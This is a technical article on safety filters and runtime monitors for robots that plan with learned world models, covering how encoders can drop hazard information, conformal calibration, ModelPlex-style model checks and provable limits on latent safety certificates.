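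This accident seems to have had a different cause from the one in Tempe. The software did lose track of the pedestrian, and Koopman writes that the car acted in a way consistent with "forgetting" that a pedestrian was nearby. However, Exponent's analysis for Cruise concludes that her intermittent classification did not contribute to the pull-over, because the software's response to a collision treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The wrong position and the map error did contribute.

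Cruise later recalled the software on 950 vehicles. In its recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, the company warned that the same fault could occur after other collisions with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car. According to an NHTSA investigation document, Cruise said that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary in the October accident. Koopman argues more broadly that a car that has probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her should not move again without at least a remote operator's approval.

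## Can the task and the monitor share one learned representation?

The ordinary camera in the wax experiment could not capture temperature, so no encoder could have recovered it from the image. But a monitor can also miss something that the camera does capture. A robot that plans with a world model already has an encoder, and the simplest way to add a safety filter is to have the filter read the planner's latent. The filter can then react only to what the encoder keeps, and designers usually train the encoder for planning.

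*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) compared safety filters that use a world model's latent with a filter that has its own encoder. The filters that used the world model's latent rejected about twice as many safe actions, and the planner reached about half as many goals with them.

### What training makes an encoder keep

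Some world models learn to reconstruct each image from its latent, so leaving out a large object increases their error. Many newer ones, called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), only have to predict the next latent. Training them reduces the average of

‖P(z, a) − z′‖²

Here z is the latent of the current observation, a is the action, P(z, a) is the predicted next latent, and z′ is the encoding of what the robot observes next. The same encoder produces both z and z′, so training can reduce the error by improving the predictor P or by making the encoder leave out whatever is hard to predict.

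*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which the encoder gives every image the same latent. The prediction error is then zero, but the latent is useless. Designers prevent this collapse by adding another objective. One option, SIGReg, pushes the latents toward a normal distribution. Another, inverse dynamics, trains a second network to infer the robot's action from the latents before and after it.

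Spreading out the latents doesn't ensure that they contain what a controller or monitor needs. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a system that has a stable part and an unstable part that grows without limit unless a controller corrects it. The unstable part doesn't influence the stable part, though the stable part may influence it. An encoder that keeps only the stable part can therefore predict its next latent perfectly, and rescaling the latents gives them the required spread.

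This encoder's abstraction is exact because the variables it keeps include all their own parents. Simão and colleagues' construction has the same property, but it starts from the hazard and adds everything that influences it. The training objective above does not refer to any hazard, so the encoder can learn a self-contained set of variables that omits the dangerous one.

Toso and colleagues also simulated a pole balancing on a cart. When they trained the encoder with prediction and SIGReg, a simple feedback controller that read the latent failed in all ten trials. The controller succeeded in all ten when inverse dynamics replaced SIGReg. A planner that searched through possible action sequences succeeded with either encoder, so the encoder trained with SIGReg had kept some information about the pole.

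An encoder can learn to keep a feature even if that feature is unpredictable. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) shows that training favours the set of features whose present values reveal the most about that set's own next values, within the latent's capacity. A traffic light that changes at random is hard to predict, so keeping it adds prediction error. But if the latent also contains a cyclist who stops at red, the light helps to predict the cyclist and may be worth keeping. In the paper's experiments, an unpredictable feature became easier to read from the latent as it became more useful for predicting others. A feature's danger has no direct effect on whether the encoder keeps it.

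### How a visible obstacle disappears

Whether a learned representation keeps an obstacle that never moves depends on the additional objective, even though such an obstacle is trivial to predict. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) found that JEPAs had trouble locating a moving dot when the background noise stayed fixed. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) explains this result. A background that stays constant within an episode but varies between episodes can supply all the spread that a rule like SIGReg requires, and its next value always equals its current one.

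Inverse dynamics reverses which dot's position the encoder retains. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment with three dots, in which researchers tried to read each dot's position from the latent. Guessing gives an error of 0.235. Without inverse dynamics, the error was 0.066 for a stationary dot and 0.277 for a dot that the actions controlled. With inverse dynamics, the error fell to 0.035 for the controlled dot, the only one of the two that revealed the action, but rose to 0.272 for the stationary dot.

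A fixed block in a robot's path resembles the stationary dot. Toso and colleagues prove, for linear systems, that if a network can recover a sequence of actions exactly from the first and last latents, the encoder has kept every direction in which those actions can move the state. This guarantee covers the robot's own position but not the position of a block it cannot move.

Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that training on actions may discard information that other tasks need, and call this "a feature rather than a bug". Discarding information often helps a planner surrounded by irrelevant movement, but a safety filter that reads the same latent may lose information it needs.

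### Three places to put the safety labels

A safety label records whether an action turned out to be safe or hazardous. Mootz and colleagues compare three existing designs, which use these labels at different points in training:

- **Planner's latent.** The designer trains the world model without safety labels, freezes it, and then trains a classifier on its latent.
- **Jointly trained latent.** The designer adds the error in predicting the label to the world model's own training objective, so that the encoder has a reason to keep what the label depends on.
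- **Separate safety encoder.** The designer leaves the world model unchanged and trains a second encoder on the safety labels. The planner proposes an action from its own latent, and the filter checks the action from the other one.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of the planner's latent. It trains an extra network on top that brings similar failures closer together, so a user can specify a new hazard with a picture. Such a network can rearrange the information in the latent but can't restore what the encoder dropped.

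Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, also train a classifier on a world model's latent. They assume that a person can tell from the image whether a failure has occurred, but the encoder can still map a safe image and an unsafe one to the same latent.

A separate encoder avoids this particular loss because it reads the original observation. It doesn't have to be trained from scratch. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests pretrained vision models as a basis for safety filters.

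### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

A neural network hardly ever gives two images exactly the same latent, so recorded data rarely show which latents are shared by safe and hazardous cases. Mootz and colleagues therefore group transitions (recorded actions and their outcomes) into cells with similar latents and similar actions. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

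Suppose a robot has recorded 20 safe transitions and five hazardous ones while driving forwards:

| Cell | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| beside a wall | 2 | 3 |
| in a corridor, block close ahead | 1 | 2 |
| in a corridor, nothing ahead | 9 | 0 |
| in the open | 8 | 0 |

If the latent keeps the block, only the cells in the top two rows contain hazards, so the overlap is (2 + 1) / 20, or 15%. If the latent loses the block, the two corridor cells merge into one with ten safe transitions and two hazardous ones, and the overlap rises to (2 + 10) / 20, or 60%. A filter could then accept the ten safe transitions only by also accepting the two hazardous ones.

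The proof that the overlap is a minimum is short. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazardous ones. A filter that accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every cell in which bⱼ is above zero. If it gives one decision per cell, it also refuses the aⱼ safe transitions in each of these cells. The share of safe transitions it refuses is therefore at least

(Σ aⱼ over cells with bⱼ > 0) / (Σ aⱼ over all cells),

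which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly these cells reaches the minimum.

The overlap depends on cell size. It would be zero for any latent if every transition had its own cell, and 100% if all transitions shared one cell and any of them was hazardous. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing latents at the same resolution, but it doesn't measure how many safe actions a real filter will refuse, because a trained classifier takes the latent itself as input and can make finer distinctions within a cell.

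### The ball and the block

Mootz and colleagues built all three designs for a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze, with a block in a different place each episode. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity and two consecutive camera images. Only the images show the block. Each action consists of five pushes. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes instead. An action counts as hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows.

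The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and about 17% of the transitions were hazardous. The researchers divided each latent into 100 groups and the actions into nine, giving 900 cells. They also made 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball, velocity and action, but the block's position makes the action hazardous in only one.

| Measure | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety encoder |
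|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs the filter separated | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| All hazards accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Block hazards accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |

The clearest evidence that the planner's latent does not represent the block comes from pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position. The filter on this latent made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs, refusing the action in 484 and accepting it in 116. Moving the block changed the latent by about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between scenes from different pairs. With the separate encoder, it changed the latent by 88% of that distance.

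The world model was trained with inverse dynamics, which does little to make the encoder retain information about a fixed block. The encoder also received the ball's position and velocity directly, so it could probably do most of its training task without the images.

It is harder to explain why joint training helped so little. Levy and colleagues predict that adding an objective will make the latent keep the features that objective needs. Mootz and colleagues gave the safety labels one fixed weight in the training objective and trained the joint model only once, so a larger weight or another run might have kept the block. Their result shows that adding safety labels to a world model isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't show that a shared latent can never work.

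The overlap figures are less dramatic than they look, because a single hazard is enough to count every safe transition in its cell, and the 96,000 transitions averaged about 107 per cell. With twice as many groups of latents, the overlap fell to about 0.85 for the planner's latent, 0.80 for the jointly trained one and 0.37 for the separate encoder. The separate encoder had by far the lowest overlap at every resolution the researchers tried. Rejecting every recorded hazard also doesn't guarantee rejecting every new one. A filter that used the separate encoder and made one decision per cell accepted slightly more than 1% of the hazards in the test data.

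The refusal rates also depend on how well each classifier learned. The researchers trained the same kind of classifier on the full state, including the exact position of the block, and it refused 26% of safe actions. The filter with the separate encoder refused only 16%, although its encoder had to find the block in an image. The full state contains at least as much information about the hazard as the image does, so this difference must come from how easily the classifier could use its input. Some of the gap between 30% and 16% probably has the same cause.

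### Equal limits can hide different misses

The three filters accepted almost the same share of hazards because the researchers adjusted them to do so. They used conformal calibration, the method that Kim and colleagues used to set the threshold for the rice bottle. Each filter's classifier gives every proposed action a danger score, and the filter refuses the action if its score is at or above a threshold τ. To accept a new hazard with probability at most δ, the designer:

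1. collects n hazardous transitions that played no part in training;
2. calculates k, which is δ(n + 1) rounded down;
3. sets τ to the k-th lowest score among them.

The method works because a new hazard from the same distribution as the n recorded ones is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The filter accepts the new hazard only if its score is among the k lowest, so the probability of accepting it is at most k / (n + 1). In the maze, n was 598 and δ was 0.02, so k was 11 and the probability was at most 11/599, or about 1.8%. The researchers took only one hazard from each episode because hazards from the same episode would not be independent.

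The calculation does not depend on the classifier's quality. Even a classifier that gave random scores would accept at most 2% of hazards, but it would also refuse about 98% of safe actions. Calibration thus controls how many hazards a filter misses, while the latent and the classifier determine how many safe actions it refuses.

The limit applies to all hazards taken together, not to each kind. Suppose 1,000 new hazards include 100 that the block causes. At the rates in the table, the filter on the planner's latent would miss 15 of these 100 and about three of the other 900, or 18 in total. The filter with the separate encoder would miss three of the 100 and about 18 of the 900, or 21 in total. The totals are similar, but most of the first filter's misses involve the block, which the planner's latent doesn't contain. In a maze with more blocks, the first filter's overall miss rate would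 rise towards 15%, while the second's would stay near 3%.

A designer who knows about the block could check its hazards separately or calibrate the filter on them alone. Both methods require labels that record each hazard's cause, and neither can reveal a problem with an obstacle nobody thought to label.

### Running the planner

The researchers then let the planner steer the ball to a goal with each filter in turn. The goal and stop percentages are out of the 109 episodes in which the block didn't cut the ball off from its goal, and the contact percentages are out of all 150. An episode counts as stopped if the ball reached neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions.

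| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and far fewer episodes ended in a contact. But the ball touched a wall in about nine of the 150 episodes, compared with one or two for the planner's latent and none for the jointly trained latent. The separate encoder had the most contacts of any filter when walls and the block were counted together.

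Calibration may explain part of this. A filter that rarely misses block hazards can miss more wall hazards and still stay within the 2% limit. The other two filters also stopped the ball in most episodes, which prevents collisions. If walls are more dangerous than blocks, a designer might reasonably prefer more refusals, or set a stricter limit for walls.

The 2% limit doesn't strictly apply to these runs because the researchers calibrated the filters on random actions, and a planner heading for a goal proposes different ones. The filter with the separate encoder also used a different classifier in these runs, trained along with the encoder. On the recorded data, this classifier refused 19% of safe actions instead of 16%.

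All the results come from one maze and one world model. The separate encoder also had a different architecture from the others, used a latent of 20 numbers instead of 192, and learned to predict braking time as well as the safety label. The filter with this encoder did better in the experiment, but these differences make it unclear how much of its advantage came from the encoder being separate.

### A separate encoder is not a hand-made split

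Like a shield with its own small set of variables, a separate safety encoder represents safety apart from the task, but the two differ in who chooses what to represent, and when. The designer of the warehouse shield leaves the robot's load out of the shield's variables before collecting any data. If load turns out to affect braking, the shield can't account for it, however many accidents it records. The separate encoder receives the whole observation, and training on hazards determines what it keeps. In the maze, it kept the block although nobody had specified that blocks matter.

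Mootz and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the ball's position and velocity, so it had no information about the block. At the same 2% limit, it rejected 56% of safe actions. The filter on the planner's latent rejected only 30%, even though that latent had also lost the information about the block, so the missing information can't explain the whole increase.

Designers can also build a fixed split into a learned model. In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) divide the latent into 128 numbers for what the robot's actions influence and 64 for everything else, and plan with only the 128. This makes planning more robust to distractions. When they added two coloured rectangles to the images of a simulated arm, the arm reached its target in 48% of trials, compared with 10% or less when it used either of two models without the split.

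The method assumes that the two parts of the world change independently. A block that stops a ball violates this assumption, because something the robot can't control then affects something it can. Byrd and colleagues designed the split for planning. A monitor that read only the 128 numbers could miss the block for the same reason that the planner ignores the rectangles, even though an object the robot can't control can still hurt it.

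A learned safety encoder is limited by what the observation contains and by its labelled examples. If the block had never caused a hazard in the training data, the safety labels would not have trained the encoder to keep information about it. The labels in the maze also rely on the assumption that the ball brakes after a refusal, so a different backup policy would need new labels and perhaps a new encoder.

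### Giving safety information to the policy

Information can also flow from the safety model to the policy. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state, and add its output to the policy's input. When the observations are camera images, the safety network takes the original image as input, and they combine its output with the features that the policy has learned for itself.

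After each episode, the method labels every state with the number of steps until something went wrong, up to a fixed horizon. The network learns a probability for each number of steps, so it can distinguish states that are usually one step from danger from those that are usually three steps away. It trains on data from many earlier policies as well as the current one. In a comparison on one of the tasks, this worked better than using only the current policy's data.

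The method is meant to correct excessive caution. In a small grid world surrounded by water, an agent that was penalized early learned to move back and forth near its starting point and rarely reached the goal. An agent that was also given its distance to the nearest water explored more and learned to finish the task.

Mani and colleagues then added the learned network to several existing algorithms. With one of them, constrained policy optimisation, they trained a simulated hand to turn a pen. The hand dropped the pen 4,797 times during training instead of 6,667, and its average reward rose from 4,154 to 7,176. In a driving simulation, the success rate rose from 9% to 47% and the total penalty for collisions fell from 2,715 to 1,997. For an agent navigating from camera images, reward roughly tripled, but the rate of safety violations fell only from 2.0 to 1.7 per hundred steps, a difference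 no larger than the variation between runs.

These results suggest that a policy can benefit from safety information without sharing its whole representation with a monitor. But the policy can ignore the prediction, and it still dropped the pen thousands of times. The method makes learning safer on average without guaranteeing safety, so it could complement a filter but not replace one.

The prediction also has a limited horizon. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. At the start of the track, the network's predicted risk is low because the danger is many steps away, although the agent can no longer turn back. A shield that worked backwards from the hazard over the whole track would mark the entrance as unsafe.

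## Can a monitor detect what its abstraction has lost?

A monitor that compares predictions with measurements can sometimes detect that its abstraction has lost a variable, because the missing variable affects something the monitor does track. If a robot slows down less than its model predicts, the model must be wrong somewhere, even if it has no variable for load. The monitor cannot detect a missing variable that makes the system unsafe without affecting any tracked quantity.

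### Checking the model while the machine runs

A guarantee computed from a model holds only while the real system behaves like that model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns this condition into a check that runs during operation. An engineer first proves with a theorem prover that the model is safe. ModelPlex then derives from the model a formula that compares two successive measurements. If the model could have produced the change between them, the safety proof still applies. Otherwise, a fallback takes over.

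Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller sets a net flow f between −1 and 1 litre a second, and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. The tank holds m litres and currently contains x. When the next measurement gives a level x⁺ after t seconds, the monitor checks that

- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, so the flow could not have filled the tank before the next decision;
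- x⁺ = x + f · t, so the level changed as predicted;
- 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, so the controller ran on time;
- neither level is negative.

Suppose a 100-litre tank contains 90 litres and the controller lets in one litre a second for two seconds. The model predicts 92 litres. If the sensor reads 93, something outside the model is adding water, perhaps a faulty valve, and the fallback can start draining the tank while there is still room for seven more litres.

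ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. A controller monitor checks the chosen flow before the valves move. A model monitor makes the comparison above. A prediction monitor checks whether a deviation of limited size could make the system unsafe before the next measurement.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in an allowed state and every pair of measurements passes the model monitor, the current state is safe. Variables that don't appear in the model, the safety condition or the monitor, such as the water's temperature, may change freely. The designer doesn't need to prove beforehand that temperature has no effect on the flow, because if warm water came in faster, the level would no longer match the prediction. But the monitor has to measure every variable in the safety condition.

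Real sensors are noisy, so requiring their readings to match the prediction exactly would trigger the fallback too often. Designers therefore allow a margin of error, which can also hide a small effect of a missing variable.

### Detection can come too late

Suppose a robot's model has the robot braking at 2 m/s², so from 2 m/s it should stop within one metre. If the brakes are the limiting factor, a parcel that adds 30% to the robot's mass reduces the braking to about 1.54 m/s², and the robot then needs 1.3 metres.

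A tenth of a second after braking starts, the model predicts a speed of 1.80 m/s, but the loaded robot is moving at 1.85 m/s. An accurate sensor would detect the difference. But if the robot started braking one metre from the ledge, it cannot brake any harder and will go over at almost 1 m/s. Testing the brakes earlier in the trip would have revealed the same difference while there was still room to stop.

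In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) make a similar distinction between bad commands and departures from the model. A monitor can discard a bad command before it takes effect, so a fallback can always recover from one. But a monitor can measure a departure from the model only through its physical effects. They prove that a fallback would have preserved safety if it had started when the departure did, but the monitor detects the departure only after that.

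The prediction monitor is meant to close this gap, but it needs a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. Mitsch and Platzer write that safety guarantees are impossible without one. For the robot, the limit would have to cover the heaviest parcel, so the designer must allow for load even if the monitor never measures it.

### Runtime checks on a learning agent

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines these monitors with reinforcement learning. If the last step matched the model, the agent chooses among the actions that pass the controller monitor. If it didn't, the agent may choose any action, because the proof behind the restrictions no longer applies. A mismatch therefore removes the protection instead of triggering a fallback, much as Alshiekh and colleagues' shield stops blocking actions once the environment departs from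 its abstraction. The safety theorem covers only accurately modelled environments and assumes that the agent observes the entire state.

In their simulation, one car has to follow another without hitting it or falling too far behind. They tested the learned policies from 12,848 starting positions and speeds. After 100,000 training steps, the policy learned without monitors crashed from 10,492 of them and followed steadily from 72. The policy learned with monitors never crashed, but it fell too far behind from 12,375 and followed steadily from only 473.

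Fulton and Platzer then added an error that the model didn't include, a 5% chance that the gap between the cars would suddenly change by two units. The policy learned with monitors now crashed from five starting points, and the other policy from 10,561. They also tried rewarding the agent for returning, after a mismatch, to situations that the model describes. At a 50% error rate, this reduced the crashes from 41 to 34. These errors were about as easy to detect as an error can be, because they changed the distance that the monitor measured.

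Researchers have recently built similar checks for learned world models. *VLA-Corrector*, a method surveyed in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), replaces the rest of a planned action sequence if the latent keeps deviating from the prediction. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating the world model's prediction error during operation and using the estimate to correct the filter's safety value, so that the filter is less overconfident. A check that compares predicted latents with encoded observations can detect only errors that reach the latent.

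### A failure with no prediction error

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which the latent model is perfect, the latent always looks safe, and the real state becomes as unsafe as one likes. (Mootz and Akhavian also worked on the maze experiment with the ball and the block.) The system has two variables:

dx₁/dt = u + c · x₂

dx₂/dt = b · x₁ − a · x₂

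Here u is the controller's input, and a, b and c are constants. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so the latent z is just x₁. A function h measures true safety:

h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5 · x₂

The state is safe if h is zero or more. The 0.5 could be any positive number.

Now let c be 0, so that the hidden variable has no effect on the visible one, and let a be −1, so that the hidden variable grows by itself. The controller does nothing, and x₁ starts at 0 and stays there. This is roughly like a parked robot whose battery heats up faster the hotter it gets, with a monitor that reads only the robot's position.

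In one run x₂ starts at exactly 0 and never changes. In the other it starts at 0.1 and grows as 0.1 · eᵗ.

| Time | Latent in both runs | Prediction error in both runs | True safety, first run | True safety, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.004 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.73 |

The second run becomes unsafe just before time 3. A monitor that receives only the latent and the inputs gets the same data in both runs, so it must give the same verdict in both. Remembering the whole history, using a neural network of any size, training on more data, or changing the alarm threshold wouldn't help. Mootz and colleagues conclude that the only remedy is to change what the encoder keeps. Their proof doesn't cover a monitor with its own sensor or encoder, because such a monitor receives other data.

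The latent model predicts perfectly because x₂ has no influence on x₁. Simão and colleagues' construction would still keep x₂, because the hazard is defined in terms of it. Dropping x₂ does not make the model's predictions any worse, so good predictions are not evidence of safety.

### Three conditions for the impossibility

In this setting, a certificate is a function φ of the latent that never overstates true safety: φ(z) ≤ h(x) for every reachable state x with latent z. If φ(z) is zero or more, the state must be safe. No certificate exists for the system above, because the lost variable combines three properties:

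- It is unobservable, meaning that it never affects the latent, now or later.
- It is unstable, so small differences in it grow.
- True safety is unbounded below along the fibre. Among the reachable states that share a latent, there are states with h as low as one likes, so no finite φ(z) is low enough.

Changing any one of these can make a certificate or a warning possible. Suppose first that c is not zero. The hidden variable then affects how the latent moves, and a monitor can calculate it:

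x₂ = (dz/dt − u) / c

This works badly if c is small. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.02 in the measured rate of change becomes an error of 2 in x₂, which shifts the calculated safety by one unit.

If a is positive, the hidden variable is stable. As long as x₁ stays within limits, x₂ does too, so the designer can assume the worst value x₂ can take.

The third property is the easiest to remove without touching the dynamics. Replace x₂ in the safety function with tanh(x₂), which rises towards 1 but never passes it:

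h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5 · tanh(x₂)

The hidden variable x₂ still grows without limit, and the monitor still can't detect it. But x₂ can now reduce safety by at most 0.5, so φ(z) = 1 − z − 0.5 is a certificate. Keeping x₁ at or below 0.5 is enough to keep the system safe, whatever the value of x₂.

The third property matters in practice even though physical quantities have limits, because a finite loss can be as bad as an infinite one. If the 0.5 in front of tanh were 5, the certificate would require x₁ ≤ −4, and a machine that operates only between 0 and 1 could never meet that requirement. For a real monitor, the worst case therefore has to fit within the machine's available safety margin.

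### Two charges against the safety margin

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, had already worked out what an imperfect latent model costs. They use a barrier function φ, which is positive in the latent states that the designer considers safe. The controller must ensure, according to the latent model, that

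dφ/dt ≥ −α · φ

where α is a positive constant. The closer φ gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all.

The real latent may move differently from the model. Let γ be the largest possible difference between the true and predicted velocity of the latent, and let L be the steepest slope of φ. The error can then make φ fall faster by at most Lγ:

dφ/dt ≥ −α · φ − Lγ

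When φ drops to −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero, so φ can't fall any further. To keep φ above zero in reality, a designer therefore needs an extra margin of Lγ/α.

Lutkus and colleagues illustrate this with two cars that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The full state has six numbers. The latent has three, for the relative position of the cars and the heading of the controlled car. An unmodelled disturbance changes the car's velocity by up to 1, so γ is 1. With L at 1 and α at 2, the margin is 0.5, so the barrier aims for a distance of 5. In the simulation, the disturbance always pushed the cars together, but they stayed at least 4.5 units apart.

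The latent in this example contains everything needed to calculate the distance between the cars, so all the states in a fibre are equally safe. In general, states in the same fibre can differ in safety. Lutkus and colleagues handle this by counting a latent as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it. In the two-variable system above, every latent has an unsafe state in its fibre, so none counts as safe and their theorem doesn't apply. They leave partial observability, such as control from camera images, to future work.

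Mootz and colleagues put a number on the variation within a fibre. In each fibre they choose one reference state. The fibre defect is the largest amount by which true safety in the rest of the fibre falls below its value at the reference state, counting only reachable states. Let D be the largest defect over all reachable fibres. Their main theorem is

h(x) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

with the following symbols:

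- x is the full state, and h(x) is its true safety;
- φ is the barrier function on the latent, and L is its steepest slope;
- γ is the largest error in the latent model's predicted velocity;
- α is the constant that limits how fast φ may fall;
- D is the largest fibre defect.

The theorem assumes that φ starts at or above −Lγ/α and never exceeds the true safety of the reference state. The earlier argument shows that φ never drops below −Lγ/α, so the true safety of the reference state doesn't either. The actual state is at most D less safe than the reference state.

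A negative lower limit on h doesn't guarantee safety. To guarantee it, the designer has to make the barrier stricter by subtracting Lγ/α + D from φ, then check that the controller can still satisfy the rule for dφ/dt with the new barrier. If it can, φ stays at or above D and true safety stays at or above zero.

The defect measures how much less safe the worst state in a fibre can be, whereas the overlap in the maze experiment counts safe actions.

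D and γ correspond to two of the ways a dropped variable can matter. If the variable is part of the hazard's definition, safety varies within a fibre and D is positive. If it only influences the dynamics, all states in a fibre are equally safe at that moment and D is zero. Load is an example of this for a robot whose safety function is its distance from the ledge. The load then appears in γ, because a loaded robot moves differently from the prediction. γ is a maximum over all reachable states, so an engineer who measures it only with empty robots will underestimate it.

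### When a stable hidden variable is still dangerous

Mootz and colleagues also calculated the bound for stable versions of their system, with b set to 1 and the visible variable kept at 0.5. The hidden variable starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and moves towards 0.5/a. The latent model is exact, so γ is zero, and the barrier φ = 1 − z is always 0.5. The reference state has x₂ = 0. The table applies their formula to several values of a.

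| Stability constant a | Highest value of x₂ | Fibre defect | Lower limit on true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 | no limit | infinite | none |

The hidden variable is stable in the first three rows, which keeps the defect finite. In the third row, though, the defect is still large enough that the system becomes unsafe while the barrier reads 0.5.

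### A test for linear systems

For linear systems, a designer can test whether the lost information rules out a certificate before training a policy or a barrier. The system has the form dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and the encoder is z = Cx. True safety is a constant plus w · x, where w lists how strongly safety depends on each variable. The test has three steps:

1. Find the directions in which the state can change without ever affecting the latent.
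2. Among these, find the ones that grow by themselves.
3. Check that safety doesn't depend on any of the growing ones.

If it doesn't, Mootz and colleagues call the safety function safety-detectable. As an invented example, let x₁ be a robot's position, x₂ the excess heat of a battery that heats itself, and x₃ the excess heat of a motor that is cooling down. The encoder keeps only position:

```
      0   0    0
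A  =  0   0.5  0          C  =  1  0  0
      0   0   −1
```

The top row of A shows that neither kind of heat affects the position, so both are permanently hidden. Battery heat grows because its diagonal entry is positive, while motor heat shrinks.

If safety depends on position and motor heat, w might be (−1, 0, −0.5). The entry for battery heat is zero, so the system passes. If safety depends on position and battery heat, w might be (−1, −0.5, 0), and the system fails.

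Suppose battery heat also affected the drive, so that the top row of A became (0, 0.1, 0). The latent still wouldn't contain battery heat, but the latent's motion would now reveal battery heat, and the system would pass with either w.

A system that passes the test has a finite fibre defect if the starting states are bounded and the controller bounds the part of the state that affects the latent. In the example with the changed top row, that part includes battery heat, so passing the test wouldn't be enough unless something also kept the battery from overheating.

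Under mild further conditions, a system that fails has no continuous certificate. The proof compares a run with two others that start with slightly more and slightly less of a growing hidden quantity. All three runs produce the same latents and so receive the same inputs, but their differences grow without limit. The certificate would have to stay below the safety value of the least safe run, which is impossible for a continuous function on a bounded set of latents. Letting the controller remember past latents doesn't help, because its memory would be the same in all three runs.

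The test excludes hidden quantities that neither grow nor shrink by themselves, such as the position of a frictionless cart. For these, the designer has to examine the reachable states directly.

### Two carts with the same latent

Such a cart carries a pole that the controller has to balance. The track extends two metres on either side of the centre, and the cart is unsafe if it leaves it. True safety is 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position, so it is 1 at the centre and 0 at either end.

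Mootz and colleagues first used an encoder that keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity and drops everything about the cart. In this system, the pole's motion depends on its own state and the force applied to the cart, but not on the cart's position or velocity. The encoder can therefore predict its own latent perfectly.

They simulated two runs, each starting with the pole tilted by 0.1 radians. The first cart started at rest in the centre of the track, and the second started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving at 0.5 m/s. The latents, inputs and prediction errors were identical in both runs throughout. The second cart left the track after 1.8 seconds, and the first left at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. For the more than seven seconds in between, no monitor of the latent could have distinguished the cart still on the track from the one that had left it.

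An encoder trained only to predict its own latent could easily make this mistake, although a designer choosing variables by hand would be very unlikely to, because the safety requirement is about the cart's position.

### Which learned encoders leave a usable margin?

Mootz and colleagues then trained encoders that compress the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity into two numbers. All the encoders learned to predict how those two numbers change over time and to imitate an expert controller. Half also had to retain enough information for a linear formula to recover the cart's position. The researchers trained 30 encoders of each kind on the same 40 runs.

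| Measure | Plain encoders | Encoders trained to retain position |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the recovered cart position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average latent-model error γ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Average charge for model error, Lγ/α | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Median estimate of D | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Both kinds of encoder imitated the expert equally well. The model error was, if anything, worse for the encoders that retained position, so an engineer choosing by prediction error could easily pick the wrong kind. The estimated fibre defect separated the two kinds completely. Some plain encoders gave nearly the same latent to a cart near the centre and one about 1.5 metres away.

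A bound is usable if the barrier's highest possible value exceeds Lγ/α + D, so that at least some states qualify as safe. True safety never exceeds 1. The typical values of these two terms in the table add up to about 1.00 for the plain encoders, which leaves no margin, and about 0.38 for the others. The result for the second group depends on α, a design choice that was 4 in these tests. Only three of the 30 encoders in that group had a usable bound at α = 1, but all of them did at α = 8. None of the plain encoders had one at any value tested.

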